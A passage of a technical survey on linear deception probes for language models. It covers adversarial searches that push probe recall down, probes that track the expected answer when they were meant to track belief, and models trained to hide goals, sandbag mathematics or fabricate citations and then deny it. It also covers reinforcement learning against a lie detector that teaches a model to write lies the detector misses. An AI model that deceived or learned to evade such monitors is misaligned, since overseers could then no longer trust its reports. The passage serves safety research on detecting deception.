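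A search for deceptive replies that the probe misses relies on a judge to decide which replies are still deceptive, and it tends to find the judge's mistakes too. Suppose a search produces 5,000 deceptive replies and 5,000 honest ones, the probe misclassifies 1% of each group, and the judge mislabels 2% of each. The probe misses 50 deceptive replies. But the judge labels 100 honest replies as deceptive, and the probe correctly classifies 99 of those as honest. About two thirds of the apparent misses would then be the judge's errors. A tester should therefore check the apparent misses by hand, or with a second judge that the search never used.

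Khanmohammadi and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the model's answer the same. Their adversary could change each pixel of an image by at most 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. They regenerated the answer from each altered image and discarded the case if even one character had changed, which removed at most 1.3% of cases in any test. If the adversary found no harmful change, the case stayed in with its original score. Because the answers were unchanged, any fall in performance was a failure of the score.

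One study tested seven scores, including probes of hidden activations, on four models and three sets of questions. In each of the 12 combinations, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean inputs and fell to 0.09 or lower under attack. The adversary knew which answers were correct and used this to lower their scores and raise those of wrong answers. An adversary without that knowledge, tested on two of the scores, reduced the median AUROC to between 0.29 and 0.44. For deception, the adversary who knows the labels is often the realistic one, since people who want a model to mislead somebody usually know which message is meant to mislead.

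The size of these drops may not carry over to text, where an adversary can't make thousands of tiny changes at once. Keeping the reply identical also doesn't fully solve the labelling problem for deception, because the same words can be a lie in one context and a line of dialogue in another. Smith and colleagues' example of Gemini being persuaded that it was Qwen suggests that a prompt can also change what the model believes. The tester therefore has to check the context and the reply together.

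#### Separating the adversary's effect from ordinary change

Even a valid gap can include losses that have little to do with the adversary. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tested a classifier of truthful and deceptive statements. When a language model rewrote lies to make them sound truthful, the classifier accepted 53.8% of them after one attempt, compared with 35.4% when the model only paraphrased them. The adversarial aim therefore added only about 18 points. The full 53.8% matters to an operator, but more varied training data might fix much of the loss caused by ordinary paraphrasing.

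Baldelli and colleagues made a similar comparison, using sessions in which the scores shown to the model were random numbers. Even in those sessions, their monitors' scores for the same repeated sentence drifted by tens of points. Without them, a tester could easily have mistaken the drift for successful evasion.

#### Checking the clean score

The clean-adversarial gap also depends on what the clean score measures. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) proposes a protocol for checking this. Its linear probe uses the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can operate a computer from screenshots, to detect malicious instructions planted on web pages. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for instructions that appeared as a visible banner.

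One of the protocol's controls replaces the malicious banner on each screenshot with gibberish of the same length, a harmless instruction, or a coloured rectangle with no text. The probe separated clean pages from gibberish banners about as well as it separated them from malicious ones. When the researchers compared malicious banners directly with gibberish, the 95% interval for the AUROC included 0.5. The probe may have been mostly detecting whether a banner was present.

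The other control applies to instructions hidden in the text the model receives. A simple classifier used only four numbers: the step in the task, the total number of steps, the length of the prompt and the change in length from the clean version. Its AUROC was 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the activation probes. The researchers built the test by adding instructions to clean prompts, which always makes them longer, so the change in length was enough to identify the altered prompts.

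Li and colleagues say that results like these show only that a probe distinguishes clean pages from this kind of attack on this test set, not that it detects malicious content. The results don't show that the probe ignores content either, because the test had only 20 injected examples and the confidence intervals are wide. Even a probe that caught all 20 could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 14% of similar examples.

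The researchers added these controls after seeing the 0.998 AUROC and tested them on only one model. They also leave attacks aimed at the probe out of scope, so the protocol examines only performance on clean inputs. That performance still has to be checked first, because if the probe detects banners, the difference between 0.998 and its adversarial AUROC measures the robustness of banner detection rather than deception detection.

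The same controls would suit deception probes. A simple rule can replace the four numbers, like the rule that only checked for denials of knowledge in Al Zami and colleagues' dataset. A tester could replace the gibberish banner with honest replies written under the same instructions and in the same style as the deceptive ones.

### Small gaps and weak searches

A measured gap is only a lower limit, because a better search within the same budget might widen it. Against the high-stakes probe, GPT-OSS-120B produced a miss rate of about 4% in the later rounds, while GPT-5 reached 64%. A tester who had used only GPT-OSS-120B might have called the probe robust.

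A search that tries more candidates is not always the stronger attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a guard model, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guard let harmful answers through on 3% of attempts against an automated search that typically tried 720 candidates per request, but on 19% against a different kind of search that typically tried 24. If the researchers had run only the first search, the guard would have looked much safer than it was. The other six safeguards showed the opposite pattern, each doing better against the smaller search than against the larger one.

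Alotaibi and Ahmed's results on their second protected model, Llama-2-7b-chat, show how a weak search can make a probe look effective. On this model, the probe for harmful requests blocked 48 of 100 altered requests, compared with none on the first model. But these 48 were exactly the requests for which the search had found no version that got past the probe. For 47 of them, the search had also failed to get a harmful answer without any safeguard, so most of the apparent protection came from requests that were hard to attack anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore report such cases as "no evading prompt found within the stated search budget" and do not credit them to the probe.

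A tester can check the search by running it on a probe with a known weakness. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to find one in the real probe is poor evidence of robustness. It also helps to use several kinds of search, report the lowest recall any of them reaches, and show how recall changes as the search budget grows. If recall is still falling at the largest budget, the measured gap is probably smaller than the true gap.

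The gap can also overstate the danger in a particular deployment, because a search with full access to the probe may find inputs that an ordinary user would never find. This is a reason to measure the gap at several levels of access, including the most realistic one.

### The missing measurement for deception

No published study appears to have measured a clean-adversarial gap for a linear deception probe under these conditions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured their reported recall of 95% to 99% on clean inputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on 152,980 transcripts from what they believe is the largest dataset of falsehoods so far. They tested on long agent tasks, but the agents were trying to complete a hidden task, not to get past the probe.

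Stress tests come closer to adversarially chosen inputs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) evaluated eight existing linear probes for truth, lies or deception on replies from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and on three datasets designed to expose suspected shortcuts. Many of the probes failed on the characters, and every one failed on at least one of the three datasets. The researchers chose these inputs to target weaknesses they expected many probes to share, and didn't search for inputs that defeat any particular probe. The results show that failures are easy to find, but not how low recall would fall under a systematic search.

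In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, models tried to evade a deception monitor and failed. They had little freedom, since the sentence was fixed and a model could influence the score only through how it processed the conversation. An adversary who writes the prompt has much more freedom. Probes for harmful requests and prompt injection went from good performance on clean inputs to almost complete failure on adversarial ones, so a large gap is likely for deception probes too. Its size can't be inferred from those results, because a deceptive response may be harder to preserve through a series of edits than a harmful request.

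Contextual falsehoods would be a practical place to start measuring the clean-adversarial gap. If a model's reply contradicts a fact established by a tool result, a tester can keep the tool result fixed, let the adversary change only the user's message, and check after each change that the reply still contradicts the fact. Introspective falsehoods, such as denying a hidden goal, would be harder to test because the tester would also have to establish after each change that the model still believes what it denies.

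## Whether the probe reads belief or the expected answer

If two labels agree on every training example, fitting a probe to either one gives exactly the same probe, and testing it on the same kind of data cannot show which label its score tracks. For a probe meant to read whether a model believes a statement, the second label is often whether the statement is the answer the context calls for. The two labels agree in ordinary conversation because people expect true answers.

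### One probe with two names

Dylan Jayabahu studies the problem in *The Truth Was Never Gone* using a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings are assigned at random in each trial so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a letter.

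Suppose that activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the true bit, and the second is 3 or −3 depending on the prescribed answer.

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Activation | Score of probe fitted on ally trials | Score of probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
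| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

On the ally trials, both coordinates lead to the same answer. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights then gives the direction w = (1, 3), which relies mostly on the larger coordinate. This probe ranks the ally trials perfectly but ranks the rival trials in the reverse of the true order. If the larger coordinate had been the true bit, the same procedure would have produced a probe that ranks both kinds correctly. Validation on more ally trials could not distinguish these two probes. Jayabahu uses the term "perfect aliasing" for this complete agreement between candidate labels on the fitting data.

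The probe's two AUROCs on rival trials must add up to one. The AUROC for the true bit is the chance that a random rival trial with bit 1 scores higher than a random rival trial with bit 0, counting ties as one half. The prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is the chance that a trial with bit 0 scores higher than one with bit 1. One of these two outcomes must occur, or there is a tie, which adds one half to each side. Therefore

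AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit.

On rival trials, the truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are opposite, so a probe that scores 0.1 against the truth scores 0.9 against the prescribed answer. Because this depends only on the labels, it holds at every layer of every model.

### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals on every evaluation trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as its label, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

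| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, fitted on ally trials | AUROC, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, gives all rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards, gives all rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

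Aliasing does not always make a probe read the prescribed answer. In the last two rows, the trained models gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, yet their ally-fitted probes mostly tracked the truth. In the models where the ally-fitted probe failed at the final layer, it ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer. One plausible explanation is that the answer becomes a larger part of the activation as the model gets closer to producing it, like the second coordinate in the example.

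A third possibility, which the game doesn't rule out, is that an ally-fitted probe may be predicting the model's output. When a model always follows the rules, the prescribed answer is also the answer it is about to give. A monitor that only predicts the output would add nothing to reading the reply.

The comparison between the two ways of fitting is not quite fair, because the mixed probe was fitted on about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe on about 350. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the results show that a linear probe can still recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The mixed probe was also fitted on labelled examples of the model lying, which an operator may not have if nobody has caught the model lying yet.

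A more serious limit is that the system prompt states the bit, so a probe could reach 1.000 by reading a copy of the prompt that the model carries forward, rather than anything the model concluded. To test this, Jayabahu replaced the stated bit with one the model had to work out by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B under an instruction to deceive, the mixed probe performed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. However, no model lied reliably about an inferred bit. In one run of 1,000 trials, the instructed Gemma model gave rivals false answers only 54.5% of the time, and the ally-fitted probe fell to 0.374 instead of nearly zero.

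A perfect readout doesn't mean that the model uses what the probe reads. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 in 1,000 of its answers to rivals truthful.

#### Aliasing in probes trained on instruction pairs

The same ambiguity affects deception probes trained on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive. Let d_honest be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction and d_deceptive the share under the deceptive one. If half the examples come from each instruction, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on a share

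½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

of them. Aliasing is perfect if the model always obeys. Kumar's estimate of how often models answered correctly despite an instruction to lie would put the agreement at about 80% to 85%, assuming no lies under the honest instruction.

Jayabahu gave the model fixed responses that did not state the bit, so no response was a lie. Probes still separated the two instructions, which shows that high separation is possible without any lie.

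### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts or models by fitting a new probe for each one. A difference in AUROC can then come from the activations or from how the probes were fitted, and readers can't tell which from the AUROCs alone.

Jayabahu tested 15 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals on one Llama-3.1-8B model, changing nothing else. A probe fitted on one version's ally trials and then frozen had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the rival trials of the other 14. Probes refitted for each of those 14 versions had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same trials. Taken alone, the refitted probes' results would suggest that some wordings make the model invert its representation of the truth.

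In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials of the same model. Both probes had classified held-out ally trials with perfect accuracy, so ordinary validation did not reveal the difference. Differences in behaviour don't explain the spread in scores. Two wordings produced almost identical rates of lying to rivals, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

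Refitting a probe is sometimes better than freezing it. In the reward-trained Gemma model, Jayabahu applied mixed probes fitted on the stated bit to the inferred bit, and their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted mixed probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests an existing monitor, while a refitted one can show whether the information is still there, but only if its training data includes cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. Otherwise, a poor result may mean only that the refitted probe learned one of these labels and was tested on the other.

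Natarajan and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.374 for one probe on prompted deception, and other studies have also found results below chance. Jayabahu concludes only that an AUROC below 0.5 does not by itself show that a model has lost or hidden the truth, and does not claim that aliasing caused these results.

### When the user expects a falsehood

The game has one-letter answers and an artificial rule about whom to deceive. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure with ordinary sentences. Its datasets cover five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a linear probe trained on any of these generalised well to the others and to most existing tests of strategic deception.

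Two other datasets separate truth from what the user expects. In the sycophancy dataset, the model first answers a multiple-choice science question with no other context. It then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and prefers a particular answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues count the new answer as a lie. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements, and a true statement counts as a lie.

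Probes trained on the other kinds of truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the "lies" are exactly the true statements, so the AUROC can be interpreted as in Jayabahu's game. A probe that tracked only falsehood would score near 0, and one that tracked violated expectations would score near 1. At about 0.55, these probes track neither well. A probe trained on the inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which suggests that it had partly learned ordinary truth with the sign reversed.

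Some of the labels are debatable. A true statement made after a request to be dishonest is not a knowing falsehood as Hollinsworth and colleagues use the term, so a falsehood detector should ignore it. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a mathematician may have been persuaded and be giving the new answer sincerely, so wrong labels could partly explain a low AUROC on the sycophancy data. However, a probe trained on that data had an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations do differ between the two groups, though perhaps according to whether the model changed its mind.

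A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, including sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, and about matched the best probe trained on each domain. Ying and colleagues conclude that activations contain some truth directions that are more general than others, and that training on one domain often fails to find the general ones. The result fits Jayabahu's remedy of including cases where the candidate labels disagree. But the probe had trained on every kind of lie in the test, so its success does not show that it would catch a new kind. A probe with 8,192 weights could also reach the same result by adding several directions that each work in one domain.

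To predict which probes would transfer, Ying and colleagues compared their directions with the formula

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Since w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance between the scores of the two probes, the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, against 56% for the ordinary angle between w_A and w_B. The ordinary angle is misleading because it counts thousands of coordinates along which activations barely vary. The data had an effective dimension below 100. However, computing the correlation requires a probe already trained on the test domain. An operator can use it to understand a known failure but not to predict how a probe will do on a kind of deception that nobody has labelled.

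Sycophantic lies seem to be represented less like other lies in chat models than in the pretrained versions of those models. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.62 in the chat version. The next section covers this and other changes caused by training.

### A scholar in the year 1500

Giving a model a persona changes the expected answer without asking the model to deceive anyone. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probes also scored these statements as more true with the persona.

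The model may come to believe what the scholar believed, at least for the length of the conversation. Smith and colleagues suggested something similar about Gemini after a prompt told it that it was Qwen. Alternatively, the probe may track the answer the persona calls for. Ghosh removed the truth direction from the activations to test whether the answers depend on what the probe reads. This reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with that answer, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

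Removing a direction is an imperfect test, because the same information may survive elsewhere. Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually perpendicular directions, each of which separated true from false in all their domains, so removing one would leave four. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism, but the causal tests in the two other studies gave similar results. Jayabahu's best readout of the truth barely changed the Gemma model's behaviour. Adding Ying and colleagues' most general truth direction to the activations made the model slightly less accurate, while adding narrower directions improved its answers.

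A further control would show whether a persona raises the probe's score for all statements or only for those the character would accept. The LessWrong post *when role playing do models believe what they say* describes a suitable comparison between two groups of statements, matched by topic and all false today. A historical character would have believed the statements in one group and rejected those in the other. Since every statement is false, a difference in score between the groups reflects the character's opinions.

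Under either interpretation, a truth probe may score a false statement as true if the model makes it while playing a character, so a lie detector that relies on the probe would not flag it.

### Models with verified hidden beliefs

In these experiments, the prompt either states the truth or pressures the model to depart from it. An auditor may instead face a model that conceals a belief it acquired in training. Two teams have tested probes on such models and reached different conclusions.

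Cooney and colleagues studied existing models from seven families that supposedly lie about their beliefs, and found limited evidence that the models held those beliefs. One was supposed to believe that its user was a woman but assumed a man in 23% of test cases. The team therefore trained 13 new models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, recorded the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, edited these lightly, and trained the model to produce them without the prompt. Some of the resulting models assume the user's gender. Others fabricate citations, or do badly at mathematics in English but not in other languages. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

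The team kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief in responses to questions that didn't ask about it. For instance, translating "I was very pleased" into French requires a choice between masculine and feminine forms. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

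They tested the Apollo recipe and their own new probe, Did-You-Lie, which reads the token where the model answers yes or no to a question such as "did you lie in the last message?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The table gives medians.

| Probe | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models |
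|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo recipe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Much of the Apollo probe's low balanced accuracy, 0.52, comes from the strict threshold. If scores for honest and deceptive answers are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 gives a balanced accuracy of only about 0.54 when the threshold flags 1% of honest answers. The AUROC shows that some signal remained.

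The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. The Apollo probe was already near chance when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender secret in its prompt, so it handles this kind of lie badly even without the extra training. Did-You-Lie had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 with the prompt, which points to the training as the cause of its drop. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. (A language model that read the reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning gave them away.)

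Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested seven of these models and an eighth that they trained themselves. Their main result is the AUROC of 0.995 on identically worded denials that are lies when one model gives them and true when another does. On that test, the probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

#### Training data

Did-You-Lie is trained on answers about which country a famous city is in. Some prompts tell the model to answer honestly, and others tell it to lie and then either admit the lie or stand by it when questioned. Cooney and colleagues discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed, so in their training data "yes, I lied" always follows a lie. A probe can score well on such data partly by recognising confessions, which doesn't help detect lies when the model denies lying.

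Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?". The data includes all four combinations of honest or deceptive first answers and honest or deceptive replies to the follow-up. "Yes" is therefore honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, so neither the word nor the first answer alone reveals the label. This separates belief from the expected answer, much as fitting on both allies and rivals does.

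The amount of data also seems to matter, since the probes kept improving on tests of sabotage by agents up to the full training set. Variety had little effect on these tests. With 39,000 examples, the number of groups they came from changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. However, the tests did not involve hidden goals, and most of the groups share the same follow-up format.

FIBS is also limited, because only 5.5% of its transcripts contain reasoning, almost none come from the model that the probe reads, and most of the situations are artificial. FAR.AI has since published *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent tasks, to train probes and to test how the FIBS probes perform as model size increases. But training on more natural lies may not be enough. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained detectors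 on lies that open models had produced themselves. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat models that had only been prompted to detect lies, and larger prompted models often did better.

#### Probe capacity

The most complex FIBS probe, called axial, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. Did-You-Lie reads one token at one layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two on the seven shared models, using honest answers to control questions as the negative class. They also included the simplest FIBS probes, which are linear and read a single layer.

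| Probe | Four assorted behaviours | Assumed gender | Poor mathematics | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Linear, one layer, trained on FIBS | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Axial, trained on FIBS | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The ranges cover four layers. At the best layer, the more complex design accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 difference between the medians. The rest comes from differences in training data and method that the researchers did not separate. The researchers chose that layer using the test results, which probably makes the linear probe look better than it is.

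In another version of the test, probe capacity made almost no difference. The researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared each model's lies about its own goal with its honest denials of goals it did not have. An average of linear probes from several layers had a median AUROC of 0.90 over the eight models. The axial probe had 0.91, as did a method with no probe, which measured how strongly the model leaned towards admitting that it had lied. A linear probe can apparently find most of this signal if the follow-up question elicits it.

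#### Test design

The AUROC of 0.995 and the drop that Cooney and colleagues report come from different models. The 0.995 was measured on lies from a model that FAR.AI trained to promote a fictional cloud provider. On the seven models from Cooney and colleagues, the axial probe's AUROC in the follow-up test was between 0.63 and 0.94. With a threshold that flags 2% of honest denials, the probe caught between 5% and 50% of their lies, compared with 94% for FAR.AI's own model. At strict thresholds, both teams' probes miss at least half of the lies on the shared models.

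Comparing one denial across two models also has a confounder. The models have different weights, so any constant difference between their activations along the probe's direction would separate the two groups, even if it had nothing to do with lying. Comparing different denials within one model avoids this, but the topic of the question then varies. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran both tests on the cloud-provider model and got similar results, 0.995 and 0.997, which makes either confounder a less likely explanation for the results on that model.

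Their direct comparison with Did-You-Lie has a different weakness. In that test, the axial probe read transcripts that included the reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden goal. A denial that follows such reasoning contradicts something written a few lines earlier. The median of 0.94 may therefore partly reflect how well the probe detects contextual falsehoods, which it was trained on. The median of 0.91 without the reasoning is better evidence about hidden beliefs.

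The deepest disagreement is over whether the model that underperforms at mathematics knows it is doing so. Cooney and colleagues take its reasoning about underperformance as good evidence that it does. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that their probe did poorly on this model because the model doesn't hold that belief in these conversations. As evidence, they report that a language model trained to answer questions about activations also did worst on this model, catching only 6% of its lies. They also point out that the underperforming model tends to write "I am trained to" underperform in its reasoning instead of stating that it does underperform.

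The written reasoning may not reflect a belief, because training taught the model to write it. But if a missed lie counts as evidence that the model had no belief to conceal, no result could count against the probe. The probe did better once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, which fits Hollinsworth and colleagues' explanation. But the example also put a deliberately wrong answer in the transcript, so the probe may have responded to the contradiction between that answer and the model's later denial.

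#### What would reconcile the results

The two teams' experiments differ in training data, probe and test. Training Did-You-Lie's single-token probe on FIBS, and the axial probe on the questions about cities, would show how much each difference contributes to the results. Both probes should then be tested on the same transcripts, without the reasoning and with the same honest answers for comparison.

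Both teams also fitted new probes for each trained model, so a drop in probe score between the ordinary model and the trained one could come from the new fit as well as from a change in the activations. Scoring both models with one frozen probe, alongside the refitted ones, would help to separate these causes.

A fully crossed test would ask every model about every hidden goal. Denying a given goal would be a lie from the model that has it and honest from the others, so every model would give both lies and honest denials. A probe that responded only to the topic of the question or to a fixed difference between models could not rank all the denials correctly.

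Settling the dispute over the mathematics model requires a measure of belief that uses neither the probe nor the reasoning taught in training. The French translations are a good example, because the word endings the model chooses show what it assumes about the user without anyone asking. If a tester requested such a translation in the same conversation as the denial, the result would show whether the belief was active there. A probe that missed the lie when the belief affected the translation would have failed, while one that missed it only when the belief had no such effect might be right.

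## Models that come to match the probe

An operator usually validates a probe on one model and then applies it to others, such as retrained versions of the first. A mimic is a model whose activations produce the scores seen in validation, but which lacks the property those scores indicated. For example, a low score may no longer mean that the model is being honest. The term does not imply that the model is trying to imitate anything.

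### Two models with the same scores

AUROC depends only on how the probe's scores are distributed for deceptive and honest responses, not on how the model came to produce those scores. Two models with the same score distributions for both kinds of response on the test set have the same AUROC, and the same recall and false positive rate at every threshold.

Suppose we apply one probe to two models, A and B. In model A, the probe's direction encodes whether the reply is a lie, while in model B it encodes whether the prompt asked for one. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 around the averages in the table, and the threshold is 2.33, as in the two-normal example.

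| Situation | In the test set? | Deceptive? | Average score, model A | Average score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, tells the truth | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| Told to lie, lies | yes | yes | 4 | 4 |
| Not told to lie, lies to hide a failure | no | yes | 4 | 0 |
| Told to lie, tells the truth anyway | no | no | 0 | 4 |

On the test set, the probe has an AUROC of 0.998 and a recall of 95% at a 1% false positive rate for both models. On lies that nobody asked for, recall is still 95% for model A but only 1% for model B. If four in five of the lies in real use are of this kind, the probe catches 20% of model B's lies. Collecting more test examples of the first two kinds would only make the estimate of 0.998 more precise. Kumar's Gemma models resemble model B, since their correct answers apparently also scored high when they were instructed to lie.

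A and B can also be the same model before and after training, in which case an operator who reruns the old test sees no change. This could happen in three ways:

- the developer uses the probe's score to train or select models;
- training for some other purpose changes the activations;
- training changes what the model believes, so that its harmful statements no longer conflict with its beliefs.

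### When the score becomes a target

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) quotes Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Mild selection against a probe can still reduce deception. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest average probe score. Each version's score is its true tendency to deceive plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score is typically about 3.5 below the average for all versions. About half of that gap is a real reduction in deception, and the rest is error. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 3, the lowest score is about 7.9 below the average, but only about 0.8 of that is a real reduction. A noisier probe therefore tends to select a model that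 has a lower score but is more deceptive than the one a more accurate probe would select.

Training puts more pressure on the probe than selection does, because training keeps producing new candidate models, each built on the changes that lowered the probe's score before.

#### Honesty or evasion

Cundy and Gleave studied a less direct use of the score, in which a lie detector helps label training data. Each conversation includes a system prompt with several facts, some of them embarrassing, and a user who asks about one of the facts. A deceptive reply contradicts the system prompt. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of the model. If it flags a reply, a careful reviewer checks the reply and penalises lies. If it doesn't, the reply goes to a cheaper reviewer, who can't spot lies and prefers them to the truth. The researchers simulated both reviewers with fixed rewards: 2 for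 an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

If the probe's recall is r and the model lies without regard to the probe, a lie earns

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

on average. This is less than the reward for telling the truth whenever r is above one third, so even a mediocre detector might seem enough.

Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a lie detector using GRPO, a method that generates several replies to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. When the detector's recall was below about 70%, the model lied in the great majority of its replies. In one run with 57% recall, 93% of replies to a sample of 100 prompts were lies, and nearly all of these scored below the training threshold because the model had learned to produce lies that the detector missed. With 95% recall, only 8% of replies were lies.

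The incentive remained even at high recall, because an undetected lie still earned the highest reward. But high recall left few undetected lies in the labelled data, and Cundy and Gleave think the reward model (a network that learns to predict the reviewers' preferences) therefore did not learn to recognise them. When they used a more powerful reward model, deception generally increased at the same recall, so the protection depended partly on the reward model being too weak to recognise the lies that the detector missed.

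A strong KL penalty and DPO also favoured honesty. The KL penalty discourages the trained model from giving its tokens different probabilities than a reference model does. At a recall of about 68%, a weak penalty led to about 90% undetected lies, and a stronger one brought deception close to zero. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of replies instead of the model's own attempts, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of recall.

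Many lies from the model trained with 57% recall scored well above honest replies but still below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

In these experiments, the probe read the original model's activations while that model processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore lower its score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. A monitor that reads the trained model's activations would have to withstand both kinds of change.

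In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. With the detector's recall set to 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of replies for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. A lie counted as undetected if it passed a fixed evaluation threshold, which differed from the one used in training. The researchers had worried that larger models would learn more readily from the few lies that the detector missed. Their reward models did favour such lies more when recall was 80% or lower, but the larger models were also more honest before reinforcement learning began, which offset this.

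Refitting the probe on the trained models' own activations did not change the share of undetected lies beyond ordinary variation between runs. This is some evidence that the activations had not drifted away from the probe, at least when training used the probe's score only to label data.

At high recall, a detector also flags many truthful replies if its training data do not match the model's replies. For the Qwen models, a probe trained on another deception dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful replies at 90% recall. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on its own replies with a detector fitted to other models' text, the detector flagged over half of the truthful replies at the highest recall settings.

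Neither study used the probe's score directly as a reward. The 2026 study cites work that did this with deception probes. That work found that models could learn to obfuscate, but a large enough KL penalty or a suitable weight on the probe's penalty prevented it.

#### Frozen and updated probes

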